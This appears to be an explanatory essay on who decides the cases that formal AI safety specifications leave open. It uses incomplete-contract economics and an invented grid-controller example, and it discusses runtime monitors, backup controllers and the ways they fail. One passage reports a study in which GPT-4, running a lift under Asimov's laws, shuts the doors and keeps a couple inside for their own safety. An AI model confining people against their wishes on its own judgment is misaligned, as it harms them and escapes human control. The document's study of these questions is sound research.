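# Who decides when a formal AI safety specification does not cover the case: residual control rights and incomplete contracts

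## Formal safety specifications and the cases they leave open

A formal AI safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Researchers want such statements for systems that run power networks, medical devices and other things people depend on, because a computer can check a system against a precise statement. When several parties have a stake in the system, they have to agree on the specification, which then works much like a contract between them. Like a contract, it leaves some cases out. Somebody has to decide what the system does in those cases, and whoever holds the right to decide may be able to profit from it.

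Economists have studied this problem as one of incomplete contracts since the 1980s. They asked who decides the matters a contract omits, and how the answer changes what the parties do beforehand. Nearly all of their results concern firms, managers and investors, so applying them to AI specifications requires inference, and some apply better than others.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

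*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every input. Weaker guarantees include a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computation increases.

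The proof holds only given the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues say must cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification and err on the side of caution where it can. The proof cannot show that the model meets this requirement, because it assumes the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also write that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will drift away from those they planned for. In one of their examples, a self-driving car may have an excellent record in road tests until human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

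A specification can take the form of a bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described one in words: an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have come to no harm had the controller done nothing. One way to put this in symbols is

Prₘ [ H(controller) = 1 and H(nothing) = 0 ] ≤ ε, for every m in M.

H equals 1 if a person comes to harm and 0 otherwise, M is the set of world models that the parties treat as possible, and ε is the highest probability they will accept. The verifier has to show that the inequality holds for every model in M. Someone has to define harm, and someone has to pick ε. "Nothing" also needs a definition. For a controller that already runs a power network, doing nothing could mean freezing the last settings or handing control to human dispatchers, and the two give different values of H(nothing).

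### Why several parties bargain over one specification

People who live with the system will disagree about these choices. Dalrymple and colleagues say in their definition that a specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has funded work on how to do that through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals aimed at economists, lawyers and other social scientists, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. It listed several open problems, including the search for "quantitative bargaining solutions", rules that turn irreconcilable differences over goals and risk into a single specification. A team might, for instance, combine the parties' requirements into one score for each possible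 course of events, or map the outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses and pick one of those.

All of this concerns how the parties settle the terms. The list does not include the separate question of who decides a case that those terms omit.

The programme has changed since then. Dalrymple originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another system's behaviour against an agreed specification before letting it act. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade the main players worldwide to use advanced AI only under such arrangements. In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part of the work because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis of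 May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Grid balancing is still an intended use, and the work on bargaining continues, with the added difficulty that the parties may know each other's preferences only in part.

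If no general agreement on gatekeepers is coming, parties will probably have to negotiate a separate specification for each application. Each time, they will also have to agree on who decides the cases that the specification does not cover.

### A grid controller that must cut someone off

Take an invented case. A developer has built an AI controller that balances an electricity grid, matching supply to demand from second to second. A grid operator will run it and a safety body must approve it. The three agree on a specification that caps the total hours of lost supply:

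Prₘ [ L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > T ] ≤ ε, for every m in M,

where Lᵢ is the number of hours in a year for which customer i has no power, and T is the cap. Part of the controller's job is to send out price signals, so that large users move their demand to times when power is plentiful. One winter evening the signals mark the hour after midnight as cheap. Dozens of data centres run software that looks for cheap power, and all of them shift their work into that hour at once. There is not enough power to go round, and the controller has to disconnect some customers.

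The specification does not determine which customers lose power. It limits only the total customer-hours lost, so any pattern of cuts that stays under T is allowed, whether the cuts fall on a hospital, a housing estate or the data centres themselves. When the total is close to T, the formula slightly favours cutting data centres, because each counts as one customer however much power it draws, but nobody chose that as an order of priority.

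The guarantee also does not cover the events of that night, because no model in M contains them. The engineers who built the models treated data-centre demand as a forecast with some random error, unaffected by anything the controller did. The proof is still valid, but only for the grids that M describes. Either problem alone would make this an *uncovered case*: a situation for which the agreed specification gives no answer, or for which its guarantee no longer holds because the world model does not include it.

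### Incomplete contracts and the right to decide

Until the early 1980s, formal economic theory dealt only with complete contracts, in which the parties write down everything that can ever happen. Lawyers had long known that real contracts are vague and omit important things. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalled how he and Sanford Grossman realized in 1983 that the critical question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide the missing things. They called this the residual control right. On their account, owning an asset means holding that right over it, so the owner decides how to use the asset in any case the contract does not cover.

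Hart gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two firms sign a long-term contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but the parties cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract permits the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would cost the plant a great deal.

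Economists call this *hold-up*. One party renegotiates after the other has invested and takes part of the return on that investment. The plant is exposed because its location is a *relationship-specific investment*, worth much more with this mine next door than without it. The plant's owners can foresee the danger even if they cannot write a contract that removes it, so they may build at an equal distance from several mines, though transport then costs more. Alternatively, they can buy the mine, which gives them the residual control right and lets them order the cleaner coal. The drawback is that a mine manager who used to own the business, and now needs permission to try out an idea, has less reason to come up with one.

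The grid operator and the developer are in a similar position. Suppose the operator has rebuilt its substations and retrained its staff around this one controller, and only the developer can change the order in which it cuts customers. The developer can charge for the change, as the mine could charge for cleaner coal. This comparison is an inference, and two of Hart's assumptions fit the grid badly. In the formal models, both parties can see what the contract left out by the time they renegotiate, and they bargain efficiently, so the only damage is to their earlier investments. During a shortage that unfolds in minutes, nobody has time to bargain, and if the world model lacks the data centres' reaction, the parties may not know for hours what went wrong. In the coal example, control mainly affects who pays whom, because the plant and the mine eventually agree on the efficient coal. During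 the shortage, whoever controls what the specification leaves open decides who loses power.

Ownership is also a less reliable guide to who decides than it was for the mine. The developer may own the software and the operator may own the switches, while the safety body owns neither but can still withdraw its approval.

### Five kinds of uncovered case

Gaps in a specification have different causes, and the grid can supply an instance of each.

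| Kind of uncovered case | Grid instance |
|---|---|
| Outside the world model | Data centres react to the controller's own signals, and no model in M includes the reaction. |
| Not expressible in the specification's vocabulary | A household with a patient on a ventilator ought to keep its power, but the specification has terms only for customers and hours. |
| Foreseen but too costly to write | The right order of cuts depends on which lines have failed, the season and the hour, and there are too many combinations to go through. |
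| Foreseen but not agreed | The operator wants to cut data centres first. The developer, which also sells to data centres, refuses, and they sign without an order of priority. |
| Observable but not verifiable | All three parties can see that the data centres moved because of the signals, but they have no record that would prove it to an arbitrator. |

One event can involve several kinds of gap. The midnight shortage lies outside the world model, and the parties may also have given up trying to agree on priorities in ordinary shortages.

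The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Nobody can draft a clause for a case that nobody has imagined, so gaps in the world model call for detection as they occur. Dalrymple and Ammann both include run-time monitoring in their plans, a continuous check on whether incoming data still fit the model. Monitoring can raise an alarm, but it doesn't settle what the system should do next. One option is to hand control to a more cautious backup controller. A missing term is easier to deal with because engineers can add it. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation in which specialists can define whatever modelling language their field needs, which should make such additions easier.

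Gaps that come from disagreement are the hardest to close. The parties know the situation and could state it precisely, so better mathematics does not help. Sometimes a party prefers to leave the gap because it expects to gain from it.

Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003) pointed out in *Undescribable Contingencies* that a complete contract is possible only if the parties can describe their wishes fully beforehand and a court can establish afterwards which of the described situations occurred. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For an AI controller, the second condition, verification, depends heavily on what the system records and who can read the records. An agreement to keep tamper-proof logs of every signal and response would make some unverifiable cases verifiable without changing the specification.

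### Why the gaps persist

Economic theory offers several reasons, some stronger than others, to doubt that formal languages and AI systems will together close most of these gaps. It is still reasonable to hope they will, because a formal language removes ambiguity and AI systems can now do much of the work of writing formal models and proofs.

The most abstract reason starts from the fact that a written contract is a finite text, while the world can vary in infinitely many ways. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, treated a contract as an algorithm that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and found that this restriction alone does not make contracts incomplete. In their model, contracts become incomplete only when a similar restriction also applies to how the parties choose among contracts. Al-Najjar and colleagues later explained the intuition, which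 is that if the parties can work out the expected value of an agreement at all, a finite agreement with enough steps comes as close to that value as they like. For example, a long list of temperature bands can replace a rule that varies smoothly with temperature with almost no loss.

Al-Najjar and colleagues then built a model in which approximation fails. Each state of the world is a list of yes-or-no features that may be infinitely long, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. The parties care about some event Z. They understand its consequences and know its probability μ(Z), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Yet for every event A that a finite text can describe,

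μ(Z | A) = μ(Z).

Knowing A does not help predict Z, so in some instances of the insurance problem they study, the best finite contract is no contract. The result requires an unusual mathematical setting with a countable set of states and probabilities that obey the addition rule for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. The authors prove that any model with these properties needs both features. A reader who finds the setting far-fetched therefore has grounds to doubt that undescribable events of this strict kind exist.

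The 1994 result seems to be the better guide for a grid, because load and voltage are continuous quantities and a fine enough list of thresholds should approximate most rules about them. A specification with no term for a ventilator patient has a much more ordinary defect, which is that its vocabulary is too limited.

A more practical explanation for incomplete contracts is the cost of writing them. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, derived incompleteness from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour, and found that it takes two forms. A contract is *rigid* when it imposes the same duty in circumstances that call for different ones, and it leaves *discretion* when it does not fully specify the behaviour. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, explained the model with an example from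 airport security. The contract language has elementary sentences about events ("the passenger's bag is red") and about actions ("search the passenger's bag"), and a more detailed contract costs more to write. The principal wants each action carried out exactly when the matching event occurs, while the agent always prefers to do the opposite.

A simple version with one event and one action shows the choice. The event is "data centres caused the shortage" and the action is "cut data centres first". Let S be the joint gain from matching the action to the event, p the probability of the event (at least one half), and c the cost of each sentence.

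- A conditional rule needs two sentences and yields S − 2c.
- A rigid rule, "always cut data centres first", needs one sentence and yields pS − c.
- No rule costs nothing and yields nothing, because the agent then does the opposite of what the principal wants.

With S = 10, c = 2 and p = 0.9, the rigid rule is best, yielding 7 against 6 for the conditional rule. If p falls to 0.6, the conditional rule is better, yielding 6 against 4. If the stake S falls to 2, neither rule is worth writing. Parties can therefore sensibly leave a gap even for a case they foresaw.

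In this set-up, the agent always decides when the contract contains no rule. An AI specification does not itself assign that decision to anyone. The decision may fall to whoever can change the software at the time, or the software's default behavior may determine the outcome.

Parties in a long relationship can also wait for each event and write a fresh instruction, or begin with a simple clause and add conditions later. Battigalli and Maggi cite American natural gas contracts, many of which gained conditional clauses over the years. But waiting works only if the parties can write the instruction after they see the event, and a controller that acts within seconds leaves no time for that. Battigalli and Maggi note that conditional clauses become attractive in a wider range of circumstances when the parties must write the contract before the event. If their reasoning holds for AI, a grid specification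 should contain more rules written in advance than an ordinary supply contract.

Drafting is also getting cheaper, which should reduce gaps, but only up to a limit. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a principal who can choose requirements from a continuous range and faces two kinds of cost: drafting the contract beforehand and producing evidence afterwards. Even small drafting costs make the best contract coarse, with only finitely many distinct requirements. If the contract draws no distinctions within an interval of length t, adding one in the middle brings a gain of order t³ but a drafting cost of order t². Once t is small enough, the cost exceeds the gain, however cheap drafting is. Evidence costs alone don't have this effect, even when they are large. The upper limit on the number of distinctions also doesn't depend on the stakes, which may be why billion-dollar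 contracts still contain phrases like "reasonable care".

Applied to AI, the result suggests that making specifications easier to draft will make them more detailed but still incomplete. However, the model has only one principal and one agent, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting several parties to agree on each new distinction.

In *Complexity and Renegotiation*, Segal (1999) traces the difficulty to the number of possibilities. In the model, only one of n future trades will turn out to be efficient, and nothing can stop the parties from renegotiating later. They may write any contract they like, including one whose outcome depends on messages they send once they know more. But as n grows, the result of any such contract approaches what they would get if they could contract only after learning which trade was efficient, so elaborate drafting gains them almost nothing.

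A grid controller that can switch off 40 districts separately has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sets of districts to cut. Segal's model fits this case only loosely, because it assumes a single efficient option. On a grid, many patterns of cuts would be nearly as good as the best one, and a short rule such as "hospitals last" captures much of the benefit.

### Gaps in the specifications that companies already use

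Evidence on how often AI specifications fail to cover a case comes from the natural-language rules that companies write for how their language models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such rules fail. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflicted. One request was for a paragraph promising a company board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing would certainly halve its costs.

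After filtering, the researchers had more than 300,000 distinct scenarios, which they put to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured either value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. At least one pair of models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

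Disagreement between different companies' models proves little by itself, since each company trains its models on different rules. Stronger evidence comes from a test of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three AI judges checked the answers and found that all five models broke the specification in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. When five models trained on the same rules give different answers and every answer breaks a rule, the rules are probably at fault, and Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradict each other in such cases. For example, "Assume best intentions" conflicts with safety restrictions when a risky request might come from a genuine researcher.

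The judges also disagreed on many answers. Pairs of them agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers, and their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements came from different readings of the text, with no obvious mistake on either side.

These numbers do not measure how often gaps turn up in ordinary use, because the researchers built every scenario to force a conflict. They also concern specifications written in prose. A formal language would remove the different readings, and a verifier could find contradictory requirements before anyone deployed the system. But one of the failures in the study would remain even if the specification were written in mathematics. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused. Some then offered safer ways for the person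 to protect themselves and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every answer because the specification had no rule that separated them. A cap on total hours of lost supply, which is already a formula, also fails to distinguish between the outcomes it allows.

### Incomplete contracting in the study of AI alignment

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) made an early and systematic attempt to connect contract theory with AI alignment. They compared a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores outcomes for a learning system, and found matching causes of incompleteness. Engineers, like contract drafters, fail to think of every contingency. Some behaviour is too expensive to engineer, just as some terms are too expensive to draft. Other behaviour cannot be taught with any known technique, much as courts cannot verify compliance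 with some terms. They concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them as contract drafters plan for gaps.

They also described how courts and customs supply terms missing from human contracts, a help that machines lack. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, knowing that this is expected even though the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A verifier is in much the same position as the robot, since it checks only the terms it is given and cannot use custom to supply missing ones.

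They said less about control rights than the title might suggest. They reported the main result of the economic theory, that the right to decide should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the joint gain, and applied it to what goals a machine should have. They interpreted "selling the firm" to an AI as giving it a reward that reflects everything its owner cares about, beyond the narrow task. They also considered how a human's power to intervene affects a machine's incentive to gather information, and how the original reward affects the terms on which a machine would accept a new one. Each case involves a human and a machine. They observed that designers and machines do not bargain over rewards as people bargain over contracts, so they thought the strategic explanations of incompleteness applied less obviously to AI.

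The developer, the grid operator and the safety body do bargain, so that reservation does not apply to them. The literature seems to have no model of who should control the gaps in a formal specification that several such parties have negotiated, though one may exist under another name, since the subject touches computer science, law and economics. Without such a model, claims about how control over these gaps shifts power among the three parties rest on an analogy with firms.

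## What the system does when it meets an uncovered case

A grid controller acts within seconds, so it will act in an uncovered case before anybody has decided what it should do. The case goes through four stages: a monitor detects that events no longer fit the world model, the controller takes a default action, somebody makes an interim decision, and the parties amend the specification. Different parties can control different stages. In the grid example, the developer probably wrote the monitor and the default, the operator's control room gives the orders that night, and all three parties may have to sign the amendment.

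Engineers have studied the first two stages closely, mostly as safety problems. The claims that follow about who gains from controlling each stage are inferences from the economics.

### Noticing that the model no longer fits

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe monitors that work like a gambler betting against the world model. The model gives a range of probabilities for what will happen next. The gambler starts with £1 and at each step stakes everything on a bet that multiplies the money by e(x) if observation x comes next. The bet must be fair, which means that

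E_p[e(x)] ≤ 1, for every probability distribution p in the model's range.

The gambler cannot expect to gain money if the model is right, but well-chosen bets make the money grow if conditions have moved outside the model's range. The monitor raises an alarm once the money reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α, however long the system runs.

In one example, an agent moves along a line, and the model puts the chance that a step to the right succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure is fair, because its expected value is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. Suppose that wind has raised the true chance to 0.95. With α at 5%, the gambler needs £20, which takes about 67 steps with this bet. A gambler who knew the true chance could choose a better bet but would still need about 59 steps. If a grid yields one useful reading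 a minute, the delay is about an hour in either case.

The monitor detects larger departures from the model sooner, and it raises the alarm at once if it observes something the model rules out altogether. The midnight surge may be such an observation, but by the time it appears the data centres are already drawing the power. Smaller shifts towards cheap hours on earlier nights would have given useful warning, but the monitor takes longest to confirm these.

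Someone also has to choose α and decide what the monitor checks, and whoever does so decides, in effect, how long the old guarantee counts as valid. Kurečka and colleagues show that some existing monitors cannot detect systematic errors that appear only in information they do not use. If data centres use more power than forecast in cheap hours and less in expensive ones, a monitor that averages the errors over the day and does not use prices could miss the pattern.

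A monitor of this type detects only gaps in the world model. In an ordinary shortage that fits the model, it raises no alarm, although the specification contains no order of priority. To find gaps in the specification, engineers would have to search it directly, perhaps by using the verifier to find pairs of permitted actions with very different results.

### Two readings of silence

What the controller may do in the meantime depends on how its designers read silence. Let A be the set of actions physically available, F the actions that the specification forbids and P the actions that it expressly permits. The two readings give different sets of allowed behaviour:

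- Permitted unless forbidden: everything in A that is not in F.
- Forbidden unless permitted: only what is in both A and P.

Logicians call these weak and strong permission, and *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) notes that most logicians long overlooked the distinction. The two readings differ on every action in neither F nor P.

During the shortage, the first reading allows any pattern of cuts that keeps total lost hours under the cap T. Under the second reading, the controller may not disconnect anyone, because the parties never listed a permitted pattern. But they did not list "disconnect nobody" either, and that is physically the worst choice. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls and protective equipment automatically disconnects generators and whole districts, which can end in a blackout. The second reading therefore works only if the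 parties have named at least one permitted action for every situation, including those they did not foresee.

A less obvious problem with the first reading is that it treats having no position as indifference. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of rules that let people choose whether to have cats but do not mention bobcats. The rules express indifference about cats and no attitude about bobcats. A controller that minimises total customer-hours cannot distinguish the two. The parties took no position on whether a hospital or a housing estate should lose power first, but the software operates as if they had agreed that it does not matter.

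The parties may never discuss the choice of reading in their negotiations. A program that blocks violations applies the first reading, and a filter that releases only listed commands applies the second, so a programmer at the developer may make the choice.

### A backup that is ready before each action

Control engineers often deal with unexpected situations by keeping a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classical version, the simplex architecture. A monitor watches a high-performance controller that is not fully verified and switches to the backup before the system crosses a safety boundary. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

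In the original simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard if the backup is itself a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. At every time step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
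2. The backup controller draws up a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and then keeps the system safe.
3. A decision module, which does the verifier's job, works through the plan using a model of the system. It accepts the plan only if the system would stay within its limits throughout, and would still do so if it went on repeating the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails, or the check runs out of time, the module keeps the old one.
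5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

When a plan passes, the system carries out its first command, which is the main controller's own proposal. When a plan fails, the system carries out the next command of the last safe plan, and the backup takes over. The main controller regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, only another safe plan can replace it, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command runs. The system therefore stays within its limits even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided when neural networks controlled the planes directly. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500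 feet apart.

Dalrymple cited this design in the original plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. It included a backup that would perform worse than the main controller but follow the specification in a wider range of situations. Ammann keeps the idea and wants a single certificate to cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

The content of the backup plan matters a great deal to the parties to a specification, because the decision module accepts any plan that stays within the limits. When the grid controller's proposals fail the check, the system uses the backup plan, whose author has already chosen who loses power, perhaps months earlier and as an engineering detail.

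In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the fallback its own specification. In situations its designers modelled, the car must satisfy a full "rulebook", a ranked set of rules. Outside those situations, it must still satisfy a smaller core specification. A backup system handles this with a separate world model that assumes less about the surroundings. There can be several levels of backup. Monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold and trigger the backup, if possible before those assumptions fail.

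The full specification S holds for every model in M, and the core specification S₀ holds for every model in a larger set M₀. On the grid, S₀ might require only a stable frequency and power for hospitals, without the cap T. Households protected only by the cap would then lose that protection whenever the models in M failed. They may have more at stake in how S₀ is drafted than in how S is drafted.

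### Where backups fail

The first difficulty is responding in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that detection is useless if the response comes after safe intervention has become impossible. It recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, the signal, the threshold, the required response, the deadline and the authority responsible for resolving the event. Naming that authority assigns a residual control right, though the paper does not call it one.

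Many systems also have no safe state in which to wait. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car can pull over, a drone can land and fast aircraft can circle until a human steps in, but a grid has no equivalent. If a plan's last command keeps five districts disconnected, repeating it forever adds lost hours every day until the total exceeds T, so the plan fails the test for permanent safety. The engineers would have to settle for plans that are safe for a few hours and hope that someone takes over in time.

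Even cars cannot always stop safely. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo had about a thousand robotaxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested a check at once that a backlog built up and the delays added to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also took down mobile networks, and that in a fire or an earthquake hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Pausing to request a check is a sensible default for one car but can worsen congestion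 when many do it at once.

The most serious failure occurs when the backup relies on the same faulty model as the main controller. The decision module on the grid would test a price signal against the models in M, in which data centres ignore prices, and would approve the plan that causes the surge. No check would fail, so the backup would never take over. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model cannot represent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared fault in sensors, models or timing can invalidate both the check and the fallback.

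A backup that sends no price signals and disconnects circuits in a fixed order would need far fewer assumptions, but the parties failed to agree on that order.

### The interim decision and the amendment

In San Francisco, Waymo had written the default rule and also made the interim decision to override it. As the blackout continued, it told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, while police directed the traffic. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo would later update its software to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively".

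Three parties to a grid specification could divide these powers. The operator's control room is the natural place for interim decisions because its staff are on duty and can reach the switches, though they may not know what caused the surge. The safety body could instead keep the decision and have an official on call. Either way, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests that whoever intervenes from outside the controller must have trustworthy observations, the authority to act and a response time that suits the hazard.

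Dalrymple's original plan called for giving stakeholders a say at a different point, through processes in which diverse groups could make "go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release, or publication". These processes would let the parties refuse a controller before it starts, and perhaps refuse each new version, but would give them no say during a shortage. In the 2026 revision, Ammann omits the phrase and asks more broadly which institutions could keep these systems accountable and open to challenge.

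Both plans put world models and specifications under version control, as programmers do with code, so an amendment is a patch. Ammann wants a database that can require a proof before accepting a change and that identifies the violated constraint when two changes conflict. Suppose the operator submits a patch that cuts data centres first and the developer submits one that cuts them last. The software could show where the patches conflict, but whoever has permission to merge changes would have to choose between them. That permission, a routine setting in most software projects, would therefore be a residual control right.

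Delgrange (2026) proposes a faster route in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. In one example, a delivery robot finds a warehouse corridor blocked, which invalidates part of its specification. A language model rewrites the specification and generates a new program, and a verifier checks the program before the robot relies on it. The verifier can confirm that the program satisfies the new specification, but not that the people affected would accept the change. On a grid, a language model could solve a shortage by raising T, and the new program would still pass verification.

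### Filling the gap by interpretation

People can try to work out what a text implies for the new case instead of amending it, as courts do with statutes and contracts. The cap on lost hours is a formula, so there is little room to argue about its literal meaning, but the parties can still argue about its purpose. Formal specifications can also contain terms from ordinary language. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications that are logical at the top level and use neural networks to recognise human concepts, so what counts as "harm" might depend on a network's output.

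In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show that a model can interpret a general safety rule as grounds for confining people. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety, releasing them only later, when it judged that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

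Among lawyers, textualists stay close to the words, so on the grid they would accept any pattern of cuts below T. Purposivists, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains in its glossary, want the reading to reflect the original purpose. They might say that data centres should be cut first, because the cap exists to protect people. Lawyers also use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for resolving ambiguities. Under one of them, the omitted-case canon, an interpreter should not add what the text leaves out, so there is no order of priority and the decision goes back to whoever is operating the controller.

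He and colleagues measured how often such differences matter. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For two of them, including one that asks for "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of scenarios. By default, the models tended to read the rules broadly, though how strongly depended on the model and the rule. Their judgments matched the omitted-case canon least.

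The researchers then told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation on the five most disputed rules. Disagreement generally fell, although for some rules only a few of the twelve methods helped. They also had a model rewrite rules until simulated interpreters with different methods came closer to agreement. Both remedies make answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and someone still has to choose the method or approve the new wording.

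Arbel and Hoffman (2026) are more optimistic in *Generative Gap Filling*. They removed negotiated terms from real contracts and tested how accurately people and language models could predict them from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a contract contains much more evidence about its missing terms than legal scholars had assumed.

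But the parties had agreed on and written down every term in the experiment. Arbel and Hoffman think the result probably extends to many terms that parties would have agreed on but never wrote, except where they left a term out because they disagreed about it. The parties then have no shared intention to recover, and filling the gap may mean taking a side. The dispute over cutting off data centres first falls under this exception. Leaving out the data centres' reaction to prices was an oversight, so the method suits that gap better, though few earlier grid agreements would show what is normal.

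The choice of interpreting model can also decide the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them and o3 flagged 35.5%. A party that could choose the model after a dispute arose could pick the one more likely to favor it. Arbel and Hoffman therefore propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name the interpreting model when they sign.

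A named judge must also judge well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automated judgments of whether AI agents had followed policy with human labels. The evaluators scored between 0.595 and 0.672 on a weighted measure of agreement, below the 0.688 that a rule always answering "compliant" would have scored. The human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time. The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a condition that software can check, and separating out the parts that remain open to interpretation. For a grid specification, those parts would form a list of matters for which the parties still need to name someone to decide.

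### Why the default is not neutral

All of this takes time, and the default stays in force meanwhile. The default therefore determines each party's *disagreement payoff*, which is what that party gets if bargaining over the uncovered case fails. In a standard economic model of bargaining, the parties split equally whatever an agreement adds to their disagreement payoffs, so a party that does better under the default also gets a better deal.

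Suppose that a permanent rule for shortages would be worth £100,000 a day to the operator and the developer together, and compare two defaults.

| Default during the talks | Operator gets without a deal | Developer gets without a deal | Operator gets with a deal | Developer gets with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut data centres first | £60,000 | £10,000 | £75,000 | £25,000 |
| Rotate cuts among housing districts | £20,000 | £50,000 | £35,000 | £65,000 |

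Each default yields £70,000 in total, so an agreement adds £30,000 and each side receives half of that. The parties may agree on the same order of cuts under either default, but changing the default shifts £40,000 a day from one party to the other through the payments they make to settle. Expecting this shift can also change what they invest in the project beforehand. The households in the second row bear the cuts, but the table has no column for them.

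A party can also profit from delay. If an arbitrator will eventually impose a rule worth £50,000 a day to each side, the operator does better under the first default until the case ends, so it has good reason to ask for another technical study. A party that controls the logs, the repair of the world model or the test for leaving backup mode can prolong a default. In black-box simplex, control returns to the main controller automatically when a plan passes the check. If the parties instead require a signature before normal operation resumes, whoever signs can prolong the default by withholding the signature.

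The parties can reduce these advantages by negotiating the default as carefully as the specification and giving it an expiry date. They also have to agree on what replaces it, or the controller will again meet a case that nobody has decided.

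## How the right to decide changes bargaining power and investment

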